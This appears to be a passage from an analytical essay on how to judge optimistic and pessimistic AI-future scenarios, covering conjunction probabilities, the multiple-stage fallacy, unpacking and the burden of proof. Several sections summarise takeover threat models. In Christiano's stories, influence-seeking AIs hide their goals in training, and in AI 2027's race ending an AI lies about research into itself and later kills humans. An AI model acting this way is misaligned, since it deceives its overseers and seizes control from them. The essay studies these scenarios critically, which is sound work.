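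Ben could put his story the same way: "Picture 100 futures that start from today. In how many do America and China agree to inspections? In how many of those does AI go well?" Nobody has tested this on stories about AI, and it may work less well there because people know less about superintelligence than about heart attacks, but it's easy to try.

### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

A story can affect expectations even if nobody argues that it will happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

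In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, such as Carter's victory, but this had no effect beyond that of imagining it. If the same is true of AI, a charming scene from 2045 could raise a reader's hopes as much as an account of how people solved alignment, although only the account gives a reason for hope. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, so a reader who can picture the scene may feel that they know how the world got there.

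### Eight steps at 80% each

Suppose Ben's story has eight steps, and he gives each one an 80% chance. That sounds optimistic. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eight succeed is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

But Ben may have more than one route. With three independent routes of this kind, AI goes well unless all three fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

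1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 0.42, or about 42%.

Both results depend heavily on the steps being independent, which is rarely a safe assumption because the steps may share a cause. Suppose that in half of all possible futures alignment is easy and governments are sensible, and each step has a 95% chance. In the other half everything is harder, and each step has a 65% chance. Each step's average chance is still 80%, but the whole story now comes true in 66% of the easy futures and 3% of the hard ones, or 35% overall.

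People can also recover from a failed step. For example, if a licensing law fails, its supporters can try again after the next election. If people rescue half of all failed steps, each step's chance of success rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance that all eight succeed rises to 43%.

| Assumption | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 17% | 42% |
| Steps share easy or hard conditions | 35% | 53% |
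| Steps are independent, and people repair half the failures | 43% | 82% |

The middle row shows how a shared cause of failure lowers the chance that at least one route works. Three independent routes with a 35% chance each would give 72%, but these give only 53% because they mostly fail together in the hard futures. The 82% in the last row is suspect for the same reason. Three routes to a good future with AI will probably all need some way of telling whether an AI is honest, and without one, having three routes doesn't help much.

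Repair also requires somebody to notice the failure in time. Larch could fix a licensing law that didn't work, but not an estimate that nobody knew was wrong, so the whole story can't be more likely than that estimate is to be right. If the estimate has a 30% chance of being right, the story has at most a 30% chance of coming true, however well Larch handles everything else.

One step can also make another less likely. For example, a treaty that prevents accidents may make voters forget why they wanted it. If eight steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all eight happen can in principle be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0 if every possible future includes at least one failed step. We can therefore learn very little from Ben's eight numbers until he explains how the steps affect one another.

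### Underrating each step

A critic can misuse this arithmetic. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which worked out to about 2% overall, but Trump won.

Yudkowsky wrote about this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. At 50% each, the remaining two stages should have left Trump with a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, gave him 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he objected to how Silver had reached it and described three mistakes people commonly make when they multiply the probabilities of stages.

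The most important mistake is to estimate the chance of passing each later stage without considering what passing the earlier ones would show. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August. Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one. People also forget that there may be a way to reach the outcome without passing every stage. And they prefer moderate probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 95% can't give an eight-step story more than 66%, and would need about 97% for each step to reach 80%. This means that people can make an outcome look unlikely by adding more steps.

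Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, warns that arguments that assign a long story a tiny probability may be especially persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy. Someone who has just learned about the Linda problem will expect a long story to be improbable.

*AI 2040* also has six main stages, and a critic who gave each of them a 50% chance would arrive at Silver's 2%. But if the United States and China had inspected each other's data centres for five years, both governments would have proved more capable and more willing than the critic expected, and the critic should then think them much more likely to manage the pause in the mid-2030s. The inspections would be much weaker evidence about whether alignment research will work. The critic should therefore raise the probabilities of the political stages together and leave that of the technical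 stage roughly unchanged.

Not everyone accepts that there is a fallacy here. Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and some readers thought he hadn't made the mistakes. One complained that the name lets people dismiss any argument with many stages without finding an error in it. Another recalled that the best participants in a large forecasting tournament had broken questions into stages all the time.

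The critics are right that multiplying the probabilities works if each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. A critic of a success story should therefore go through it in order and update at each stage, as Lifland and Griffin's participants did. Yudkowsky says he has never used the method and doesn't recommend it. That seems too strong, because the method is useful for finding the stage on which two people disagree, even if neither should trust the product.

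### When people list the parts

A list of alternatives has a different effect from a chain of steps. "AI goes well because of a treaty, a technical breakthrough or something else" describes the same event as "AI goes well", so the two should be equally likely, but people often judge the longer version more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler built *Support Theory* (1994) around people's tendency to judge a possibility more likely when someone "unpacks" it into its parts, and less likely when someone unpacks the alternative.

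Karnofsky's account of how the world might avoid an AI takeover ends with a list of ways out, and this unpacking may make success seem more likely. An equally long list of ways to fail would make it seem less likely. Neither list changes the actual odds, though either may remind the listener of a possibility they had forgotten.

Unpacking can also lower estimates. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, describe an earlier experiment in which people gave lower estimates for "death due to pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than for "death due to disease", probably because the list drew attention to weak examples. Similarly, an optimist who adds four weak routes to one good one may leave the audience less hopeful.

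Psychologists have also tried unpacking to reduce the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) explain in *Backward planning* that this happens partly because people predict by imagining the steps of their plan from start to finish. Since they are planning to succeed, they leave out interruptions and obstacles. People writing success stories work in much the same way.

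In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Across their studies, listing the parts of a task made people less likely to underestimate how long it would take. Later results are mixed. Some similar methods had no effect, and in one case a detailed, concrete plan made people even more optimistic. Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthened estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance.

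Which parts people list also matters. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning italics and bold type, which are quick to add, made the estimates shorter. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The researchers think people imagine in more detail the steps that come after the one mentioned. If so, a story told mostly from the treaty onwards could make the years before the treaty seem short.

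Peetz, Buehler and colleagues showed in *Bigger Not Better* that more detailed spending estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Students who simply predicted their spending for the next week said $83 on average and spent $131, while those who first listed their expenses said $170 and spent $173. But for a weekend, those who made lists predicted $117 and spent $79, while the others were off by only $14. Listing simply raised the predictions, which helped when they were too low and hurt when they weren't. In the study of weekly spending, people bought only about half of the things they had listed.

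This suggests that writing out every step may not be enough to produce a realistic forecast. Planning backwards from the finished task may help more. In all four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned backwards predicted later finish times than people who planned forwards. Wiese and colleagues compared predictions with actual finish times in only one experiment, and there the backward planners' predictions were more accurate.

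An author could likewise start with a trustworthy AI in 2040 and work backwards, asking at each step what must have happened just before. The AI Futures Project did something like this when its writers went back to add the missing programme for verifying a treaty. The experiments were about everyday tasks, so one can't infer much from them about stories that cover decades.

### When a story doesn't have to be probable

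Ben has a good answer to nearly all of this. He meant his story only to show that a route exists. If the route works, Ana is wrong, whether its chance of happening is 17% or one in a thousand. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to relying mainly on scenarios to judge its probability.

For this purpose, more detail helps even though it makes the story less probable, because it gives Ana more to attack. For example, step 3 might win over the AI companies by letting them keep their data centres closed to outsiders, while in step 6 inspectors enter those data centres and find a secret training run. Each step might be 80% likely by itself, but they can't both happen, and multiplying eight separate probabilities would not reveal that.

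Most details don't matter in this way. Larch has 200 researchers, but the story would work equally well with 150, so a critic shouldn't count the odds against exactly 200. The check on A0 is different, because if it fails there may be no way to trust anything that follows. A critic can test a detail by changing it and seeing whether the later steps still happen. If they don't, the detail is worth arguing about.

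Ben's answer has limits, though. As Kokotajlo argued about the worldbuilding contest, a story can't simply assume that alignment is easy. And few pessimists believe that success is impossible. If Ana says instead that no route has more than a 1% chance, a story that merely could happen doesn't refute her claim, and Ben has to discuss probabilities after all.

People go from claiming that a good outcome is possible to forecasting that it is likely, without noticing the change. Ana objects that Beijing would never sign, and Ben replies that he is only showing what is possible. Ten minutes later he says, "So there's a way through this, which is why I'm not too worried." He would need a forecast to justify that, and he declined to give one. Ana can ask him what odds he puts on his story and any others he has in mind. If he says 2% in total, he can still call a good outcome possible, but he should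 be very worried.

A company makes the same mistake if it shows that its safety plan could work and then treats this as permission to build the system. Outsiders who would be harmed by a failure need to know how often a plan like that would work.

Recommended plans such as *AI 2040* fall in between, because they assume that somebody makes the right choices. Suppose a plan has eight steps, of which three are decisions a president can simply make and five depend on how companies, rivals and AIs respond. If each response independently has an 80% chance of going as planned, the plan has a 33% chance of working once the president adopts it, and that is the figure to use when comparing it with other plans. Somebody outside the government who wants to know whether the whole plan will happen also needs to include the president's three decisions. If each of those also has an 80% chance, the figure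 falls to 17%.

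## Must pessimists be equally concrete?

Ben can ask Ana for the same detail. If he has to say who does what in 2028 and why it works, she should have to say how a company's AI gets from writing code to ending human life, and why each step leads to the next. This is the symmetry objection, which Shah raised against Yudkowsky in 2021.

"AI will kill us all" has some of the same faults as "AI will go well." It is clearer about the outcome, but it has no date, so a pessimist can keep believing it through any number of good years. It also leaves out everything that happens between now and then.

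### Which steps do critics find missing?

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares many worries about AI but complains that people jump from vast intelligence to extermination as if the steps between were obvious. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours and knows that people could switch it off. He argues that it could still negotiate, deter people from attacking it, or move to the asteroids, where it would have plenty of material and nobody to fight. He thinks that if pessimists assume it can invent ways to defeat governments, they should also assume it can invent ways to avoid the conflict.

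Some of his other alternatives, such as an AI manipulating people or making itself impossible to control, would still be takeovers even if everyone lived. His argument is therefore stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of loss of control. An AI could also want both the asteroids and the Earth.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to an earlier step, denying in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence. AI companies expect their models to program ever better versions of themselves, an idea known as recursive self-improvement. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

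But some pessimists do give specific figures, which Newport can dispute. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027. A factor of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, counting the time that experiments take. The scenario also allows for diminishing returns. If ordinary research would run into its limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

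The most pessimistic researchers also list the main steps of their argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives four: AI progress won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Newport disputes the first and Kornetzke the last. This is an argument rather than a story, since it describes no dated events, but a critic can still say which step fails.

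### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar complaint for years. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said pessimists argue in the abstract from a few premises and keep adding doubtful ones as they go.

In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI that maximises the number of paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He also objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

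Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He added that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets, often without special training. In 2022 he expected later models to do sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do them, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

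Alexander has a much better record on how capable AI will become. But the trend supports only the first of MIRI's four steps. It doesn't show what goals a smarter AI will have. It also doesn't refute all of Pinker's argument, because even a brilliant AI may have to wait for the results of a slow experiment.

Alexander had written that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words aloud on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. In November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) used those words as its first heading, above the passage from AI 2027 in which AI kills nearly everyone. Pessimists could reasonably feel that they can't win, because they seem too abstract until they write a story, and then the story sounds ridiculous. Yudkowsky had similarly said that optimists' ideas look much worse once anyone adds events. A reader who finds either kind of story ridiculous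 still has to say which step would fail.

Pinker also attacks Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. He notes that Alexander gave no dates, which is a fair objection, since nobody can check odds without a deadline. Pinker then points out that 2027, the most likely year according to AI 2027, is six weeks away. A referee would have to flag that too, because AI 2027 gives that year for the arrival of AGI, and most people in its story die in 2030.

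In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire with Rand as the judge, Pinker wins a point for calling such odds "moods with decimal points". They may well be moods, but if Alexander had written "a serious possibility" instead, readers would have had less idea how strong the mood was, as Kent found in 1951. It is more useful to ask where the odds come from, which *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists among the topics of a podcast with Pinker. Anyone who puts the risk near zero should answer that question too.

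### Christiano's two stories of failure

Pessimists have been writing stories of disaster for years. One of the best known is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part story that doesn't involve an evil genius.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel informed than to inform them. Trial and error works well for the easier goals, and machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. So automated police departments hide their failures and discourage complaints, companies profit by manipulating customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good.

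For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to fix without AI, and that AI also aims at something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something is wrong, but others are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second part, some AIs seek influence for themselves. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well. It then makes itself useful and looks harmless. Sometimes one fails openly, for example when an automated company runs off with the money. If people handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. The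 influence-seekers no longer gain anything by behaving well, because people couldn't recover control anyway. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which generals issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave another reason people might be unable to turn back. Once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, nearly every worker is an AI that doesn't want them to reverse the decision.

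These stories explain why one thing leads to another, but they have no named companies or dates. They are about as concrete as the five steps at Larch would be without the 1% rule. The first part is also hard to check, since Christiano expects people to disagree about whether it is happening. A critic could make it easier to test by comparing a police department's reported crime with an independent survey of victims. If reported crime falls but the survey figure doesn't, that piece of the story has come true.

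### How the race ending gets to extinction

AI 2027's other ending has companies, dates and a vote. The outline is as follows:

1. OpenBrain's AIs realise that they will need to align the next systems to themselves, rather than to humans.
2. Researchers discover that their AI has lied about the results of research into its own workings, and suspect that the finished research could have exposed it.
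3. Despite the outcry after the leak, the committee votes to carry on. The evidence is speculative, and the people making the decision would lose power by slowing down.
4. The AI waits until alignment seems to be solved. Meanwhile it cures most diseases, ends poverty and makes the world very stable.
5. Its successor, Consensus-1, covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. After about three months, it decides that the remaining humans are in the way and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

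Steps 2 and 3 are good examples of concrete storytelling because the people in them have understandable reasons for a terrible decision. A critic can dispute those reasons, for example by arguing that the outcry might be so great that no official would dare to continue.

Kornetzke's question of why an AI would kill people instead of building around them applies to the last step, which is the one Pinker quotes. In his quotation, the reason given is that people are "too much of an impediment", which could mean anything from committing sabotage to occupying land needed for solar panels. But by then people have already lost control, and whether they live depends on what the AI wants. Without the killings, the ending would be very different for the people in it, but they would not regain any power.

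*AI 2027* records that the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so even they thought 2027 was probably too early. They considered the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI begins to speed up its own development.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In 2019 Christiano wrote that if AI advanced fast enough, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory instead of across the world. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thought this could be close. Patel introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, speaking for himself.

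The danger begins when companies automate AI research, which quickly gives them more and better research labour. Christiano thinks this might, within a year, produce AIs much better than people at almost everything. Along the way, the developers would probably lose control of what they were building. Slowing down would be risky, because the labs' security is weak and somebody could steal the system or the techniques behind it. He also doesn't think the labs' risk assessment is good enough to notice trouble and respond.

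He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and much higher than 10% if developers move at full speed without serious precautions. He gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within the year if there is no slowdown. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that one built that year would do so before the year ended (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

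Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. On the same assumption, this figure can't be for the coming year alone, because it is higher than the chance that superintelligence arrives in that year. It presumably covers a longer period, but a referee should ask how long.

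Christiano's forecast has a deadline, unlike most warnings about extinction. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that will count against odds of one in three, but it won't refute them.

### Can you predict the winner without the moves?

Pessimists sometimes argue that they don't need these stories. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict losing. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would find a better method than any Ana could describe, so even if her method is weak, Ben shouldn't conclude that he is safe.

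In chess, this prediction rests on a track record. Players have ratings based on past games, and the standard formula for player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

The Elo formula predicts that a grandmaster rated 2,500 will score about 99.99% against a beginner rated 800. The calculation requires both players' ratings but not the moves they will play.

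AI has such a record in some areas. MIRI points to the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Nobody has a rating for superintelligence against humanity, because the two have never competed. Pessimists can point out that humans came to dominate every other animal, but that is a single result between very different competitors.

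Chess also has fixed rules and an equal start. If the grandmaster had only a king and the beginner had a full set of pieces, the grandmaster's skill wouldn't help much. Humanity starts with the armies, the power stations and the off switches. But people are giving AI more control every year, as Christiano's stories describe, and a cleverer AI may find strategies that nobody knew were possible.

Fixed rules also make learning easier. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days without seeing a human game, because it needed only the rules to practise against itself. Politics and biology have no complete set of rules to practise with, which is Pinker's point about experiment. Christiano is less reassured and, according to Patel, thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it.

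The chess analogy is weakest on aims, because chess players know before the first move that one can win only if the other loses, while Ana and Ben disagree about whether AI's aims will conflict with ours at all. If the grandmaster is Ben's coach instead of his opponent, Ben should be very glad that the grandmaster's rating is high.

The analogy supports the claim that if a superintelligence tries to defeat humanity, it will probably succeed. Shah accepted something close to this in 2021. But the analogy can't show that an AI will try, and pessimists need a mechanism for that as much as optimists need one for alignment.

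Ben could also use this argument and say, "I can't tell you how engineers will make AI safe, but they usually manage it in the end." He too can point to a track record, including cars and aeroplanes. But that record comes mostly from technologies whose accidents people could learn from, so Ana can ask him whether this will be true of AI.

### Are there more ways to fail?

Another defence is that success needs many things to go right, while failure can happen in many ways. If Ben shows that one disaster story is implausible, plenty of others remain. Christiano accepted in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely, but still thought things would go badly if training routinely produced influence-seeking AIs that people couldn't weed out. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says he could cut almost everything he was about to say and some risk would remain.

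This is a good reason not to demand one exact story, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Ben can describe the same futures the other way round. AI takes over only if it has a bad goal, hides that goal from every tester, gains enough power, and nobody stops it. Disaster then requires many steps, and humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Since this argument works equally well for both of them, they have to settle what AI will be like if people take no special trouble over it.

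Christiano's argument about the default in *What failure looks like* is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, since influence helps with most of them, while the goal its developers intended is a narrower target. But the number of possible goals doesn't determine how likely each one is. Far more arrangements of steel girders would fall down than stand up, yet most bridges stand because engineers don't arrange girders at random.

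Training doesn't choose goals at random either. Christiano notes that developers modify successful systems gradually, so an AI may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But once it is that sophisticated, wanting a little more influence could improve its score as much as understanding its task a little better. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training will produce influence-seekers, though he finds it very plausible that it will do so by default.

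In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky similarly called danger likely by default "but not assured". He said the danger depended partly on how accurately developers reward their AIs, and he thought companies had commercial reasons to do this accurately.

The way AI 2027 was written is only weak evidence that AI would go badly by default. AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending, and it ended in extinction. The hopeful ending was written afterwards and was harder to write, because it had to be steered towards a good result. But the writers reached extinction by choosing what they thought most likely at each step, and people who expect AI to be misaligned will tend to write misaligned AIs. It would be more informative if optimists followed the same procedure and also kept ending up with disaster.

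### Who has to prove what?

If neither side can establish the default, each tends to say the other has the burden of proof. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, thinks people no longer share a standard for what justifies believing a claim about the future, and that the AI debate shows this especially clearly.

Pessimists usually want developers to carry the burden of proof, just as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. An optimist might reply that anyone who wants to ban a technology that could cure diseases should first show that it is dangerous.

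Both are rules for deciding what to do under uncertainty, and someone can adopt either without learning how likely disaster is. "You can't prove it's safe" may be an excellent reason to wait, but it isn't a reason to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, nor is "you can't prove it's dangerous" a reason to relax.

The more confident people are in a probability estimate, the more they should have to explain. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so it needs to explain why each of Karnofsky's ways to avoid it would probably fail. Alexander puts the chance of disaster at one in four, so he only has to show that some routes to it are hard to dismiss. He also gives humanity a three in four chance of surviving, so Ana could reasonably ask him for a success story too.

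### How hard would it be to build?

Both sides leave out engineering details. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, describe a common argument with two parts. The first is that AIs that automate AI research will rapidly become far better than people. The second is that large numbers of these AIs will then invent things like molecular nanotechnology (machines that build with individual molecules) in a year or two. They find the first part quite plausible, but say almost nobody has worked out how hard the inventions in the second would be.

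Their essay, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, proposes choosing a technology, defining it concretely, and stating what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. The next step is to estimate how much time or what resources the AIs would need.

Such estimates can work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples and that the failures might look much less impressive.

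They also answer people who say that modelling a superintelligence is like a beginner predicting a grandmaster's moves. They suggest starting with weaker AIs, for instance a billion that each match the best human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, much smarter ones could too. Ana wouldn't have to foresee the grandmaster's moves if she could show that an ordinary club player would win from the same position. If the billion AIs would probably fail, she would know that her story needs abilities beyond theirs, and Ben could ask which ones.

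The only public example that Denain and Ho know of is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in a matter of weeks. If the factories and panels in AI 2027's last step doubled every two weeks, they would grow about ninetyfold in three months, so a critic could ask how many Consensus-1 had at the start. Optimists could use the same estimate to test the enormous growth that pays for everyone's income in AI 2040.

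Yudkowsky's example of microscopic machines showed that nanotechnology matters to both optimistic and pessimistic stories. If even a billion expert AIs would need fifty years to build those machines, both kinds of story would need a different machine.
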